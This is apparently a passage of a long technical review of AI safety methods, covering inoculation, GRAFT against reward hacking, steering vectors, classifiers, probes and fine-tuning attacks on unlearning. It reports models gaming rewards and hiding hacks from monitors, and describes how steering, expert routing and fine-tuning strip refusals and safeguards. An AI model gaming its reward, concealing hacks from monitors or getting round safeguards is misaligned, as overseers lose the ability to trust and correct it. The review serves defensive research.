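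One remedy is to show the model some good behaviour under ordinary prompts. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, studied datasets in which 95% of the examples showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait. They repeated the clean 5% until it filled a quarter of the training run, paired it with varied prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait, and inoculated the rest. In all six set-ups, models trained this way showed the unwanted trait less often than models trained with ordinary inoculation when the prompt didn't request it. Labelling a mixed example as clean did much more harm than inoculating a clean one, so developers should inoculate any example they are unsure about.

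Another method supplies the trait through removable weights. Riché and colleagues train a LoRA adapter on the unwanted trait, freeze it, attach it while a second adapter learns the task, and then discard it. This also works for abilities that no prompt can bring out. In one test, the training answers were in French and encoded with a cipher that the model didn't know. The model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, whereas an inoculation prompt didn't prevent it from learning the cipher. In three set-ups where ordinary inoculation left hidden triggers, the simplest version of the adapter left none that the researchers could find. However, it preserved less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompts or preventative steering did. Across the nine set-ups compared, the uncertainty was too wide to say how much better the adapters are overall.

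### What a reward penalty teaches

In reinforcement learning, an alternative is to detect hacks and punish them. A monitor, which may be another language model or a simple keyword check, reads each answer, and the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the monitor flags an answer. Suppose an honest success and a hack both earn 1, and the penalty is 2. A detected hack then earns −1, but an undetected hack still earns 1. If the undetected hack is easier than the real task, training will favour it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) cites earlier work in which training against a monitor sometimes produced concealment but sometimes produced honesty.

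*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of concealment. A small model answered questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earned extra reward for adding certain words. The monitor flagged "actually", "exactly" and "quite", but missed "indeed". After training with a penalty, the model consistently used "indeed".

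### How GRAFT uses an imperfect monitor

Ward and colleagues propose gradient routing adapter fine-tuning (GRAFT), in which the monitor's flags determine which parameters learn from an answer but do not affect the answer's reward. GRAFT applies gradient routing to a pretrained model. It freezes the original weights and adds two small sets of neurons, a retain adapter and a forget adapter, to the MLP in every layer. Together, the adapters are about 0.7% of the model's size in Qwen3-8B, and they have no effect when training begins.

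Both adapters are active while the model writes its answers. Both learn from an answer unless the monitor flags it, in which case only the forget adapter does. Flagging doesn't change the reward, so the model gets no extra reward for hiding a hack.

The size of each update depends on the answer's "advantage". In GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning that GRAFT modifies, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by a measure of the group's spread. Suppose two flagged hacks and one honest success each earn a reward of 1, and one honest failure earns 0. The average is 0.75, so before division the honest answers have advantages of 0.25 and −0.75. Only these two answers update the retain adapter, so training would on balance push it away from the answers it learns from. GRAFT leaves flagged answers out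 of the average, which becomes 0.5, so the honest advantages become 0.5 and −0.5.

GRAFT also doubles the forget adapter's gradient on flagged answers, because only that adapter learns from them. Without the doubling, training would reinforce detected hacks more weakly than undetected ones, so the monitor would act as a mild penalty. Adam would otherwise cancel some of this scaling, so Ward and colleagues calculate Adam's divisor from the gradient before masking and doubling. Hu, Yu and colleagues did much the same for gradient projection.

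The retain adapter must eventually work alone, so GRAFT also includes "anchor" updates, which turn off the forget adapter and train only the retain adapter. For Qwen3-8B, these updates used ordinary programming problems that offered no opportunity to hack. Anchor updates change the forward pass, so GRAFT does not act only on gradients. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter, leaving a model with slightly wider MLPs that needs no monitor or special serving code.

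### The comparison on Qwen3-8B

The main test used an arithmetic game from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it returns both its solution and the file that tests the solution. It can hack the task by making the test always pass, by removing the check that it used each number once, or by substituting an easier problem. Ward and colleagues deliberately limited the monitor so that it caught every test that always passed but neither of the other hacks. Before reinforcement learning, they also fine-tuned the model on some examples, after which it hacked the task 4.7% of the time.

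| Model | Share of answers that hacked |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| No intervention | More than half |
| Reward penalty | About 26% |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | About 22% |
| GRAFT, before deletion | Up to 38% |
| GRAFT, after deletion | 1.6% |

With the penalty, the model stopped using the hack that the monitor could detect and removed the constraint check instead. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who could see only the monitor's flags would have thought the model was honest.

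The version without routing also had two adapters and had one deleted at the end, so extra neurons and deletion can't explain GRAFT's result. After deletion, the GRAFT model's solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's in a version of the game with no way to cheat. The figures average eight training runs for GRAFT and three for each alternative.

Inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced hacking in this test but did not eliminate it. Inoculation worked better in Khalifa and colleagues' version of the experiment, where hacking fell from nearly 100% to almost none once they removed the prompt. When Ward and colleagues changed the game so that only half of the prompts allowed hacks, inoculation did as well as GRAFT. They had tuned the learning rate separately for GRAFT but not for inoculation, which may have made the original comparison slightly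 unfair.

### The test on Qwen3-32B

Ward and colleagues also tried GRAFT with supervised fine-tuning on a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The training data were records of stronger models doing programming tasks, and half of the records contained reward hacks. The researchers labelled only a random fifth of the hacks. They then tested the model on 99 new tasks that it could cheat on, with and without a prompt telling it to cheat.

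When told to cheat, the GRAFT model never did, while the same design without routing cheated on about 80% of the tasks. The original model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on about 30%. GRAFT matched the filtered model's rate of correct solutions. Refusing to cheat when asked isn't always desirable, since a developer may want a model to look for flaws in a test, so the result mainly shows how strongly GRAFT reduced the tendency to cheat.

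Without the prompt, the methods differed little. Nearly all of them, including the version without routing, cheated on fewer than about 5% of the tasks. The version without routing also solved more tasks correctly than GRAFT.

Each method had only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown. Even for this one model, zero cases in 99 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The labels were a random sample of the hacks, which is easier to learn from than the output of a monitor that always misses the same kind of hack.

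### Why GRAFT might work

It isn't obvious why GRAFT reduces hacks that the monitor misses, because the retain adapter can learn from them. Ward and colleagues offer three possible explanations.

The simplest explanation is that once detected hacks earn full reward, the model has little more to gain from discovering others. For example, if it already earns full reward by making the test always pass, removing the constraint check adds nothing. This fits the Qwen3-8B experiment, in which the other hacks never became common. It can't explain the Qwen3-32B results, because the training examples there were fixed. It also doesn't explain some tests in six small environments, where the model kept producing undetected hacks throughout training.

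The forget adapter may also act as an inoculation. If training it on detected hacks also makes undetected hacks more likely, the undetected ones will change the retain adapter less. But GRAFT did better on Qwen3-32B than a frozen adapter trained on the labelled hacks in advance, so a fixed inoculation can't be the whole explanation. The model trained with GRAFT also cheated less than one trained on perfectly filtered data. An overshoot like the one in preventative steering might explain this, though the researchers did not test it. If the forget adapter also makes cheating more likely on honest examples, the retain adapter will learn to counteract it, and that learned effect will remain after the forget adapter is deleted.

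The last candidate is absorption, as in pretraining. Undetected hacks may mostly strengthen hacking features that the forget adapter already has. The evidence for this in GRAFT is weak. Shilov and colleagues found some support for absorption in gradient sizes during pretraining, but Ward and colleagues did not see a similarly strong separation between the two adapters in exploratory tests in small environments.

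### Where GRAFT fails

All these explanations depend on some connection between the hacks the monitor catches and those it misses. In one small environment, the model added three-digit numbers and could earn extra reward by using the same filler words as in the banana example. When Ward and colleagues swapped the words the monitor could detect with those it could not, the GRAFT model hacked about 60% of the time.

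GRAFT can also prevent the model from learning the real task. Because hacks keep their full reward, the model may end up producing only hacks, leaving no honest answers to reinforce. This happened in one version of a sorting task, where a reward penalty did slightly better. The forget adapter also learns from honest answers, so it can pick up useful skills that are lost when the developer deletes the adapter.

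Anchor updates made little difference for Qwen3-8B, but without them, performance on the real task fell almost to zero in two of the six small environments. In the main tests on these environments, the anchor updates included a penalty for flagged answers, so the monitor had some influence on the reward, though much less than with an ordinary penalty.

Ward and colleagues chose environments where penalties lead to undetected hacking, and did not measure how common such environments are. Their monitors followed simple rules, while a production system would probably use a language model. A developer with several monitors can use some for penalties and others for routing. Penalties make most sense when a monitor misses few kinds of hacking.

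### The audit of preventative steering

Training away one habit can also change others. In November 2026, Tang and colleagues published an audit of preventative steering on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. They fine-tuned each model on data that encouraged either hallucination or sycophancy and increased the steering strength from 0 to 3. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series of tests, and the models' answers stayed coherent.

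Refusal behaviour changed much more. For the hallucination vector, the table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench, a standard safety test.

| Model | No steering | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2 | 6.3 |

Most of the change had happened by a strength of 1.25, when all the models still scored above 96% for hallucination. The vector therefore affected refusals more than the trait it was meant to control. Some of the improvement probably just repaired damage from the fine-tuning. Without steering, harmful requests succeeded against Llama 61% of the time after training on the hallucination data, but only 8% after training on the sycophancy data.

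With the sycophancy vector, the changes were smaller and the safety tests gave conflicting results. On Llama, the HarmBench success rate rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe requests on another test, XSTest, fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. On the larger Qwen model, the HarmBench success rate was unchanged at the end, while XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%. A developer who ran only one of these tests could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

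The audit doesn't show whether preventative or inference-time steering is safer, because Tang and colleagues tested them on different models. They applied inference-time steering to the original models, which scored between 4% and 34% for the unwanted traits, and preventative steering during fine-tuning that otherwise raised those scores to between 89% and 100%. Subtracting the vector moved the original models' scores even further below the fine-tuned models' range, so no choice of strengths could match the two methods at the same level of the trait. Using the same coefficient for both wouldn't solve this, because preventative steering counteracts new training, while inference-time steering was changing models that had little of the trait to begin with. The researchers also ran the refusal tests only on the preventatively steered models. A fair comparison would apply inference-time steering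 to the fine-tuned models, as Chen and Arditi did with new facts, and run the same refusal tests on both sets of steered models.

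## Steering and filtering at inference

A host can adjust or remove a steering vector or a filter without retraining the main model, but either one has to work on every prompt, most of which are harmless.

### Computing and applying a vector

The usual way to make a steering vector is contrastive activation addition (CAA). The developer collects pairs of texts that differ in one behaviour, such as refusing and complying, runs them through the model, and records the activations *h* at one layer. The vector is the average difference over the *N* pairs:

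*v* = (1/*N*) Σ [*h*(*x*ᵢ⁺) − *h*(*x*ᵢ⁻)]

Here *x*⁺ shows the behaviour and *x*⁻ does not. Whatever the two texts share tends to cancel, so *v* should mostly represent the behaviour. At run time, the serving code adds the vector with a strength α:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The code can instead set the amount of the behaviour's direction in the activation to a chosen value *c*:

*h*′ = *h* + (*c* − *d* · *h*)*d*

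Here *d* is *v* scaled to length one, and setting *c* to 0 removes the direction.

For example, suppose each activation has only two numbers. One pair gives (3, 6) and (1, 1), which differ by (2, 5). Another gives (5, 2) and (1, −1), which differ by (4, 3). The average difference is *v* = (3, 4), which has length 5, so *d* = (0.6, 0.8). The table shows the result of each operation on two new activations.

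| Operation | Starting from (2, 1) | Starting from (4, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the amount along *d* | 2 | 0 |
| Add *v* with α = 0.5 | (3.5, 3) | (5.5, −1) |
| Remove *d* | (0.8, −0.6) | (4, −3) |
| Set the amount along *d* to 5 | (3.8, 3.4) | (7, 1) |

Adding *d* shifts every activation by the same amount, whether or not the prompt is related to the behaviour. Removing *d* does not change the second activation, because that activation has no component along *d*.

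The right steering strength may depend on the topic. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, computed a direction for Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model, from politically sensitive prompts and matched controls. Without steering, the model refused all eight prompts about Tiananmen. As Frank subtracted more of the direction, the model began to evade the questions and then to answer them factually, and at a strength of 35 it refused none. Adding the direction at a strength of 50 produced refusals on 75% of prompts about internal party politics but on none about Hong Kong, where the model gave slanted answers instead. These percentages are rough because there were so few prompts per topic.

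### When a vector steers the wrong way

Steering can also shift a model's behaviour in the opposite direction from the one the developer wants. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (October 2026), Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues cite earlier work in which CAA vectors did this on 30–50% of inputs, and they trace much of the problem to a small part of the vector.

They begin with a word that signals the wanted behaviour when it opens an answer, such as "I" for refusal (as in "I can't help with that"). They then estimate how sharply the cross-entropy loss on that word bends as the steering vector changes. The second derivatives form a matrix *H*, and the curvature along *v* is

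*v*ᵀ*Hv* / ‖*v*‖²

A small change in the vector along a direction of high curvature can change the output a lot, and the effect varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose the second derivative is 1,000 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and *v* is (0.2, 1). The first entry supplies about 4% of the vector's squared length but 40 of the 41 units of *v*ᵀ*Hv*, so setting it to zero removes nearly all the curvature while barely changing the vector.

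Azizi and colleagues estimate the fifteen sharpest directions and subtract the steering vector's component along them. That component accounted for 1–5% of the vector's squared length. The procedure takes less than two minutes per layer on one graphics processor and adds no computation when the model runs afterwards. They tested it with vectors meant to strengthen refusal. The table shows how often two models refused harmful requests, with ranges across the steered layers.

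| Model | No steering | Original vector | Cleaned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |

The original vectors, which were built to make both models safer, made them less safe. Cleaned vectors did better in all 25 settings where the researchers scored full answers, including settings that tested sentiment and sycophancy. Flipping the sign of a bad vector helped less than cleaning it. At one layer of Qwen, flipping gave a refusal rate of 68%, compared with 98% for the cleaned vector.

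Azizi and colleagues describe the sharp component as noise. That fits the incoherent text it often produced, but subtracting it made Llama refuse every harmful request, which looks more like a consistent signal pointing the wrong way. Some of the scoring is also uncertain. Before steering, a third model, Mistral, had a refusal rate of 12% according to a keyword test but 52% according to a language-model judge. All three models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the same correction works on frontier models.

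### Side effects on refusal

A steering vector that works as intended can still weaken refusals. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two vectors that a company might reasonably use. The first was meant to reduce needless refusals, and they computed it from harmless instructions paired with compliant and refusing replies. They computed the second from requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON. They then gave the steered models 400 harmful requests from HarmBench.

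The compliance vector raised Llama-3-8B's share of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%. The benefit was tiny because the unsteered model refused only 2% of harmless prompts. The JSON vector has no obvious connection with safety, but it raised Llama-2-7B's share of harmful answers from 0% to 11.5% and its share of valid JSON outputs from 61% to 74%. Both vectors also made the models easier to manipulate with hostile prompts.

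Suppose a model refuses whenever a score *w* · *h* is above 0. Adding a steering vector changes that score by

α(*w* · *v*)

With the vector (3, 4) from the earlier example and *w* = (1, −1), *w* · *v* is −1. The activation (2, 1) starts with a score of 1, so the model refuses, but any α above 1 takes the score below 0 and stops the refusal. This can happen with any vector that overlaps with whatever the model uses to recognise harm, even if the vector doesn't represent compliance.

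Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the predicted words most at the start of an answer, where models usually begin a refusal. A model that has already opened a JSON object or written "Sure" tends to continue in the same way. When they plotted the activations in two dimensions, about 60% of steered harmful prompts fell on the harmless side of a boundary. This fits the same explanation, but such plots distort distances, so the percentage means little.

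*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), a separate audit of CAA vectors, found that their effect on the success of hostile prompts grew with model size. Removing the part of each vector that interfered with refusal only partly restored the original level of safety. The vectors also caused more refusals of harmless prompts.

Xiong and colleagues had some early success computing the compliance vector from a mixture of harmless and harmful prompts. The curvature correction might also help, but Azizi and colleagues judged each vector mainly on the behaviour it was meant to change, so their results don't show whether a corrected JSON vector would leave refusals unchanged. A developer therefore has to test the steered model as a new configuration. Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests whenever the vector, its strength or the steered layers change.

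### Steering by choosing experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a host can steer by changing which experts run. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, begin with paired texts, just as CAA does, but count how often the router sends tokens to each expert. For expert *i*, the score is

Δᵢ = *p*ᵢ⁽¹⁾ − *p*ᵢ⁽²⁾

where the two terms are the shares of tokens that use the expert in the first and second sets of texts. If the first set contains safe replies and the second unsafe ones, a large positive Δ marks an expert that the model uses more for safe replies.

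At run time, the serving code raises the router's score for a chosen expert to just above the highest score in the layer, or lowers it to just below the lowest. For example, a router might give four experts probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 and run the top two. If the serving code promotes the fourth expert, that expert replaces the second and gets slightly more weight than the first. The first expert still supplies about half of the output, which helps the model keep working normally.

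Across six models, this raised the share of safe replies by up to 20%, and Fayyaz and colleagues report no increase in refusals of harmless prompts. They also used it to make models rely on a supplied document instead of what they learned in training. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, accuracy rose from 28% to 45% on questions where the documents contradicted each other, and stayed at 95% on an ordinary reading test.

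Promoting the experts associated with unsafe replies lowered safety by up to 41%, and combining this with a known hostile prompt completely removed the safeguards of gpt-oss-120b. Someone using a hosted model can't access the router, so the attack is mainly available to people who hold the weights. The results also suggest that safety training had changed some routes through these models much more than others.

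### Deciding when to steer

Steering only when a prompt calls for it can limit side effects, but it shifts much of the difficulty to determining when to steer. In *Residual Paving*, Hinkley and Najafirad (2026) tried to make Gemma-3-4B give safe, reframed answers to a chosen set of prompts that it normally refused, while still refusing other harmful requests. A small gate uses activations from the first four layers to determine whether to change activations in later layers.

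Refusals on the chosen prompts fell from 88.6% to 4.0%. But refusals on other harmful requests also fell, from 81.6% to 65.3%, because the gate sometimes opened for them too. When Hinkley and Najafirad replaced the gate's outputs with the correct labels, refusals on the chosen prompts fell to 0.2% and the model treated all other prompts as before. The change to the activations therefore worked when the gate was correct, and the remaining error came from the gate. Even with an extra veto, the gate opened for 2.6% of harmless prompts and 7.9% of harmful prompts outside the chosen set. The test had only 98 such harmful prompts, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

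### Classifiers for prompts and answers

A gate like this is a small classifier, and like a filter, it has to tell similar requests apart. A filter usually scores each text by how likely it is to be harmful and blocks anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

An input classifier checks the prompt. If it blocks a request before the main model starts, the host saves the compute needed to generate an answer. But the classifier has to predict from the prompt alone what the model would write. An output classifier checks the answer, so it can catch dangerous text that came from an innocent-looking prompt. It must either keep up with the model as it writes or make the user wait, because the host can't reliably take back text the user has already read.

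Anthropic relies on classifiers for its most capable public models. In June 2026 it launched Claude Fable 5, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with some safeguards lifted for a small group of approved users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers as smaller AI systems that watch for harmful cybersecurity requests and outputs and block the model from responding. Anthropic deliberately sets them to catch some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". A request then has to look clearly safe to get through, so a user who slightly fools the classifier may reach only harmless material. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

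According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct flags, so it isn't a false-positive rate. Most flags are probably false alarms if serious misuse is rare. If one session in 10,000 were harmful and the filter flagged 5% of sessions, at least 499 of every 500 flags would be mistakes.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries. It then rewrote the classifier's "constitution", its rules for what to allow and block, and retrained the classifier on new data built from those rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related interventions by about 85% in testing, while the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. If so, most of the earlier interventions had affected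 requests that Anthropic now considers safe to answer. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked for general users, because the same request can come from a drug developer or someone planning a weapon.

### Probes on activations

A probe checks the main model's activations for signs of harm. The simplest kind computes *w* · *h* + *b*, where *h* is the vector of activations and the developer fits the weights *w* and the offset *b* to labelled examples. Xiong and colleagues found that such a probe could separate harmful from harmless prompts with high accuracy at layers throughout the models they tested.

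High accuracy alone is weak evidence that a probe has found anything meaningful. Frank's probes for political topics were 100% accurate, but so were control probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. With thousands of activations and only a few hundred examples, a linear rule can usually fit any labelling. Frank then left out one political category at a time during training and tested the probe on the missing category. The real probes scored 91–100%, while the controls fell to chance. Developers should likewise test safety probes on kinds of harm absent from the training data.

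Models that recognise the same topic can also respond to it differently. Frank describes four models whose activations all revealed the same sensitive topic perfectly. One refused to answer, another produced propaganda, a third gave the facts and the fourth made up an unrelated story. A host can therefore use a probe to block requests that the main model recognises but would answer anyway. Steering can shift the probe's score just as it shifts the model's own refusal score, so a host that also steers the model should either have the probe read a layer before the steering or recalibrate the probe.

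Probes are attractive mainly because they need almost no computing. Llama-2-7B does roughly 7 billion multiplications for each token, while a probe on 4,096 of its activations does 4,096. Adding a steering vector takes similarly little computing. A separate classifier has to run its own forward pass, so one with a tenth of the main model's parameters adds roughly a tenth to the computing if it processes every token once. A host can reduce this by using a probe to select which requests go to the classifier, but anything the probe misses then never reaches the classifier. If the probe uses 0.1% of the main model's computing and sends 5% of requests to the classifier, which uses 10%, the two together add 0.6% on average.

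### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

A filter can send a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. When Fable 5 launched, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered most flagged requests, and Opus 5 later took over this role for biology. A student who triggers the filter with an innocent question still gets an answer, so the host can set a lower threshold than it could if every flag led to a refusal. The weaker model also limits how much help a malicious user can get from a flagged request, but requests that the classifier misses still go to the stronger model.

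The arrangement works less well for people who specifically need the stronger model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a deeplearning.ai article, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also required users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. Such records help a host investigate misuse, but the requirement led some evaluators to withhold their private test questions.

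The Interconnects newsletter article *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's description of safeguards against using Fable 5 for certain work on developing frontier AI. These safeguards make Fable 5 less effective instead of switching to another model. They use methods such as changing the prompt, applying steering vectors or adding small fine-tuned components to the model. Anthropic said that users would not see the safeguards. Hiding them may make them harder to probe and evade, but an honest user can't tell whether a poor answer reflects the model's limits or a deliberate restriction.

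### How quickly and precisely a host can respond

A host can change a threshold, add a blocking rule or withdraw a steering vector within hours, because none of these requires training. Building a better classifier takes longer. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic had a new classifier ready less than three weeks after suspending the model. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more routine coding and debugging. The biology update took several weeks. These changes are still much faster and more limited than retraining a frontier model, and they don't affect its abilities in other subjects.

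A host can also give people different levels of access to the same weights. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes two versions of one model with different safeguards. Fable is for the public, and Mythos is for vetted users in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Roland and colleagues' switchable modules also allow this, but only for subjects the developer chose before training, whereas a classifier can cover a new subject after the model is finished.

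The drawback is that the host has to keep the filters running. Anthropic runs automated checks on every user request to Fable 5 and 5.1, though the great majority are harmless. Filters now also affect whether a model is released to the public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), ties the general release of the company's new frontier models to better filters against misuse in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

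## Fine-tuning by someone who holds the weights

Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, so no safeguard in the weights is strictly permanent, but some are harder to undo than others. Refusal training usually leaves the harmful knowledge in the weights, so a few dozen examples can be enough to make the model answer harmful requests. Teaching a model dangerous material it never learned takes far more text, and someone who can find that text.

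### What decides the result of a relearning test

In a relearning test, the tester plays the attacker, so a safeguard can look strong simply because the attack was weak.

How much forgotten knowledge fine-tuning restores depends heavily on the data. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), fine-tuning restored the most when it mixed the forgotten examples with retain data, and indirect substitutes restored far less. But a model that recalls a fact after training on it may only have learned it again. Improvement on facts that the fine-tuning left out is better evidence that unlearning had not removed the knowledge, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses held-out questions for this reason.

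Training settings can also decide the outcome of fine-tuning. *Distance Is Not Enough* reports that a learning rate that is too low recovers nothing, and one that is too high destroys the model. The choice of optimiser mattered even more, and three of the five settings tested were too weak to count as attacks. Lee and colleagues tried ten learning rates in their oracle experiment to guard against a poor choice.

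A single fine-tuning setting can still be enough to show that a safeguard fails. *BLADE* (2026) presents an unlearning method that scored 0.97 in one test of forgetting facts about fictional authors while keeping other abilities, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. Fine-tuning for one pass over the forgotten data, at one learning rate, weakened the unlearning from both methods.

The tester must also choose whether to compare the models' gains or their final scores. Suppose fine-tuning raises one model's score on a dangerous subject from 30% to 50% and another's from 45% to 52%. The second model gained less but ends up more dangerous. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* therefore compares models that start from nearly the same score.

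A low score after fine-tuning can also mislead. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) covers eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the forgotten subjects by 27 percentage points after RMU and by 30 after a variant of it. Some other versions recovered little, but only because unlearning had already ruined the model's general abilities.

### Relearning biology from Wikipedia

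Shilov and colleagues ran a relearning test on their 254-million-parameter Wikipedia models. They fine-tuned every parameter on half biology articles and half other articles, and counted the steps until the loss on biology fell to that of an ordinary model. For comparison, they applied RMU to an ordinary model and fine-tuned it the same way.

| Model | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
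| Ordinary model after RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The ordinary model saw roughly 190 million tokens of biology during pretraining, counting repeats. Recovery took about half that many biology tokens after SGTM and about 7% as many after RMU. The filtered models had never trained on the labelled biology articles, so SGTM's similar result is good evidence that its deletion removed most of what the model had learned from those articles.

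In absolute terms, the protection is still modest. The fine-tuning batches were the same size as the pretraining batches, so 350 steps take less than 4% of the computing used to train the original model. An attacker with enough biology text could run those steps much more easily than pretrain a new model.

The difference between 325 and 350 steps probably means little, since all the reported counts are multiples of 25 and the gap may be a single measuring interval. The early part of the test is more informative about an attacker with little data. For the first 150 steps, SGTM kept a higher biology loss than even the strictly filtered model.

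SGTM also left the model slightly worse at general knowledge than filtering did, and that damage alone might make it relearn slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, which were slightly worse at general knowledge than the finished SGTM model. They used the checkpoint at 8,500 steps for the weak filter and 8,000 for the strict one. SGTM recovered in about the same number of steps as the weakly filtered model and stayed ahead of the strictly filtered one for roughly the first 100 steps.

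General damage therefore doesn't explain SGTM's resistance. It can't explain the sevenfold gap with RMU either, because the fully trained filtered models were better than an ordinary model at general knowledge and still took almost as long as SGTM. The check did reveal a weakness in SGTM, whose biology loss at first fell faster than the weakly filtered model's before the two curves met. Shilov and colleagues infer that SGTM had removed some of the biology only superficially.

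The comparison covers one unlearning method with one set of settings, and others may last longer. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that slowed relearning in Llama 2 more than gradient ascent and two other standard methods did, though it fell short of retraining without the forget data.

### Tests with very little data

Cloud and colleagues used a much smaller attack on the models they had trained on children's stories. They fine-tuned each model on 64 forget stories and recorded the lowest forget loss it reached. When every forget story was labelled, the filtered model resisted best. RMU had the highest forget loss before this fine-tuning but lost most of its advantage afterwards. After a correction for the general damage that Expand-Route-Ablate had done, it resisted about as well as RMU; without the correction, it seemed to resist better. Combining the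 two worked better than either alone. When some labels were missing, Expand-Route-Ablate resisted better than filtering but performed worse on the retain stories.

A forum reader criticised the unequal retraining in Cloud and colleagues' larger virology test, which had used only two biology documents. The researchers replaced it with a test in which they retrained the model on samples from its original training mixture, which included some hazardous biology, and ran the new test twelve times with different data.

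In the new test, the loss on web text returned almost to its original level, while the loss on hazardous biology stayed about 0.1 above its original level, compared with 0.18 in the original test. The effect is real but small, since a rise of 0.1 means that the model gives the right token about 10% less probability.

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtering and with entropy maximisation, the unlearning penalty that trains a model towards uniform guessing. They fine-tuned each short-story model for 75 steps on 128 sequences from each forgotten category. The table gives compute ratios on those categories, where 1 means the model is as good as an ordinary one.

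| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Entropy maximisation | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.26 | 0.30 |

Entropy maximisation lost nearly all its effect, while GRAM resisted fine-tuning as well as filtering did. DEMix has the lowest scores, but it did just as poorly on the core stories, so it is another case of a model that looks resistant because it performs poorly overall. GRAM's resistance also depends on how the developer sets it up. Fine-tuning brought the ratio to 0.78 when the core never learned from restricted data, and to 0.97 when it always did.

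With the 800-million-parameter models trained on real text, the attack used 512 sequences from each forgotten subject, or 1.3% of the training text on that subject. The researchers allowed up to 200 passes over the sample and kept the best result. Fine-tuning again reversed most of the effect of entropy maximisation, and GRAM resisted it about as well as filtering did.

In the scaling experiments, GRAM and filtering both became more resistant to fine-tuning as the models grew, but partly because of the test's design. The fine-tuning sample stayed at 512 sequences while the training data grew, so its size relative to the training text on each subject fell from about a fifth for the 50-million-parameter model to about 0.2% for the 5-billion-parameter one. Someone attacking a larger model would presumably collect more data, so the trend doesn't show that large models are harder to restore.

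### Filtering in a larger model

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gave filtering a stronger test. The researchers pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them without text on dual-use biology, and then fine-tuned them on biothreat-related documents. The filtered models substantially resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps.

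The filtered models' resistance was only partial. According to *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, fine-tuning could improve their performance, but it remained well below that of the unfiltered model even after all 300 million tokens. An attack that combined fine-tuning with harmful documents in the prompt defeated every defence tested.

In the Wikipedia test, by contrast, 92 million tokens were enough for full recovery, but the two tests had very different targets. The small Wikipedia model had learned its biology from a limited set of encyclopedia articles, while an unfiltered model with 6.9 billion parameters had presumably learned from much more. The more an unfiltered model knows about a subject, the more an attacker has to teach a filtered one before it catches up. But an attacker may not need the filtered model to catch up. Safety depends on whether the model knows enough to help with a particular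 harmful task, and recovery of a benchmark score is only a rough guide to that.

### Refusals under attack

Refusals are much easier to undo. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 open-weight models kept refusing harmful requests after nine kinds of tampering, most of them forms of fine-tuning. The models had up to 8 billion parameters, and five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened.

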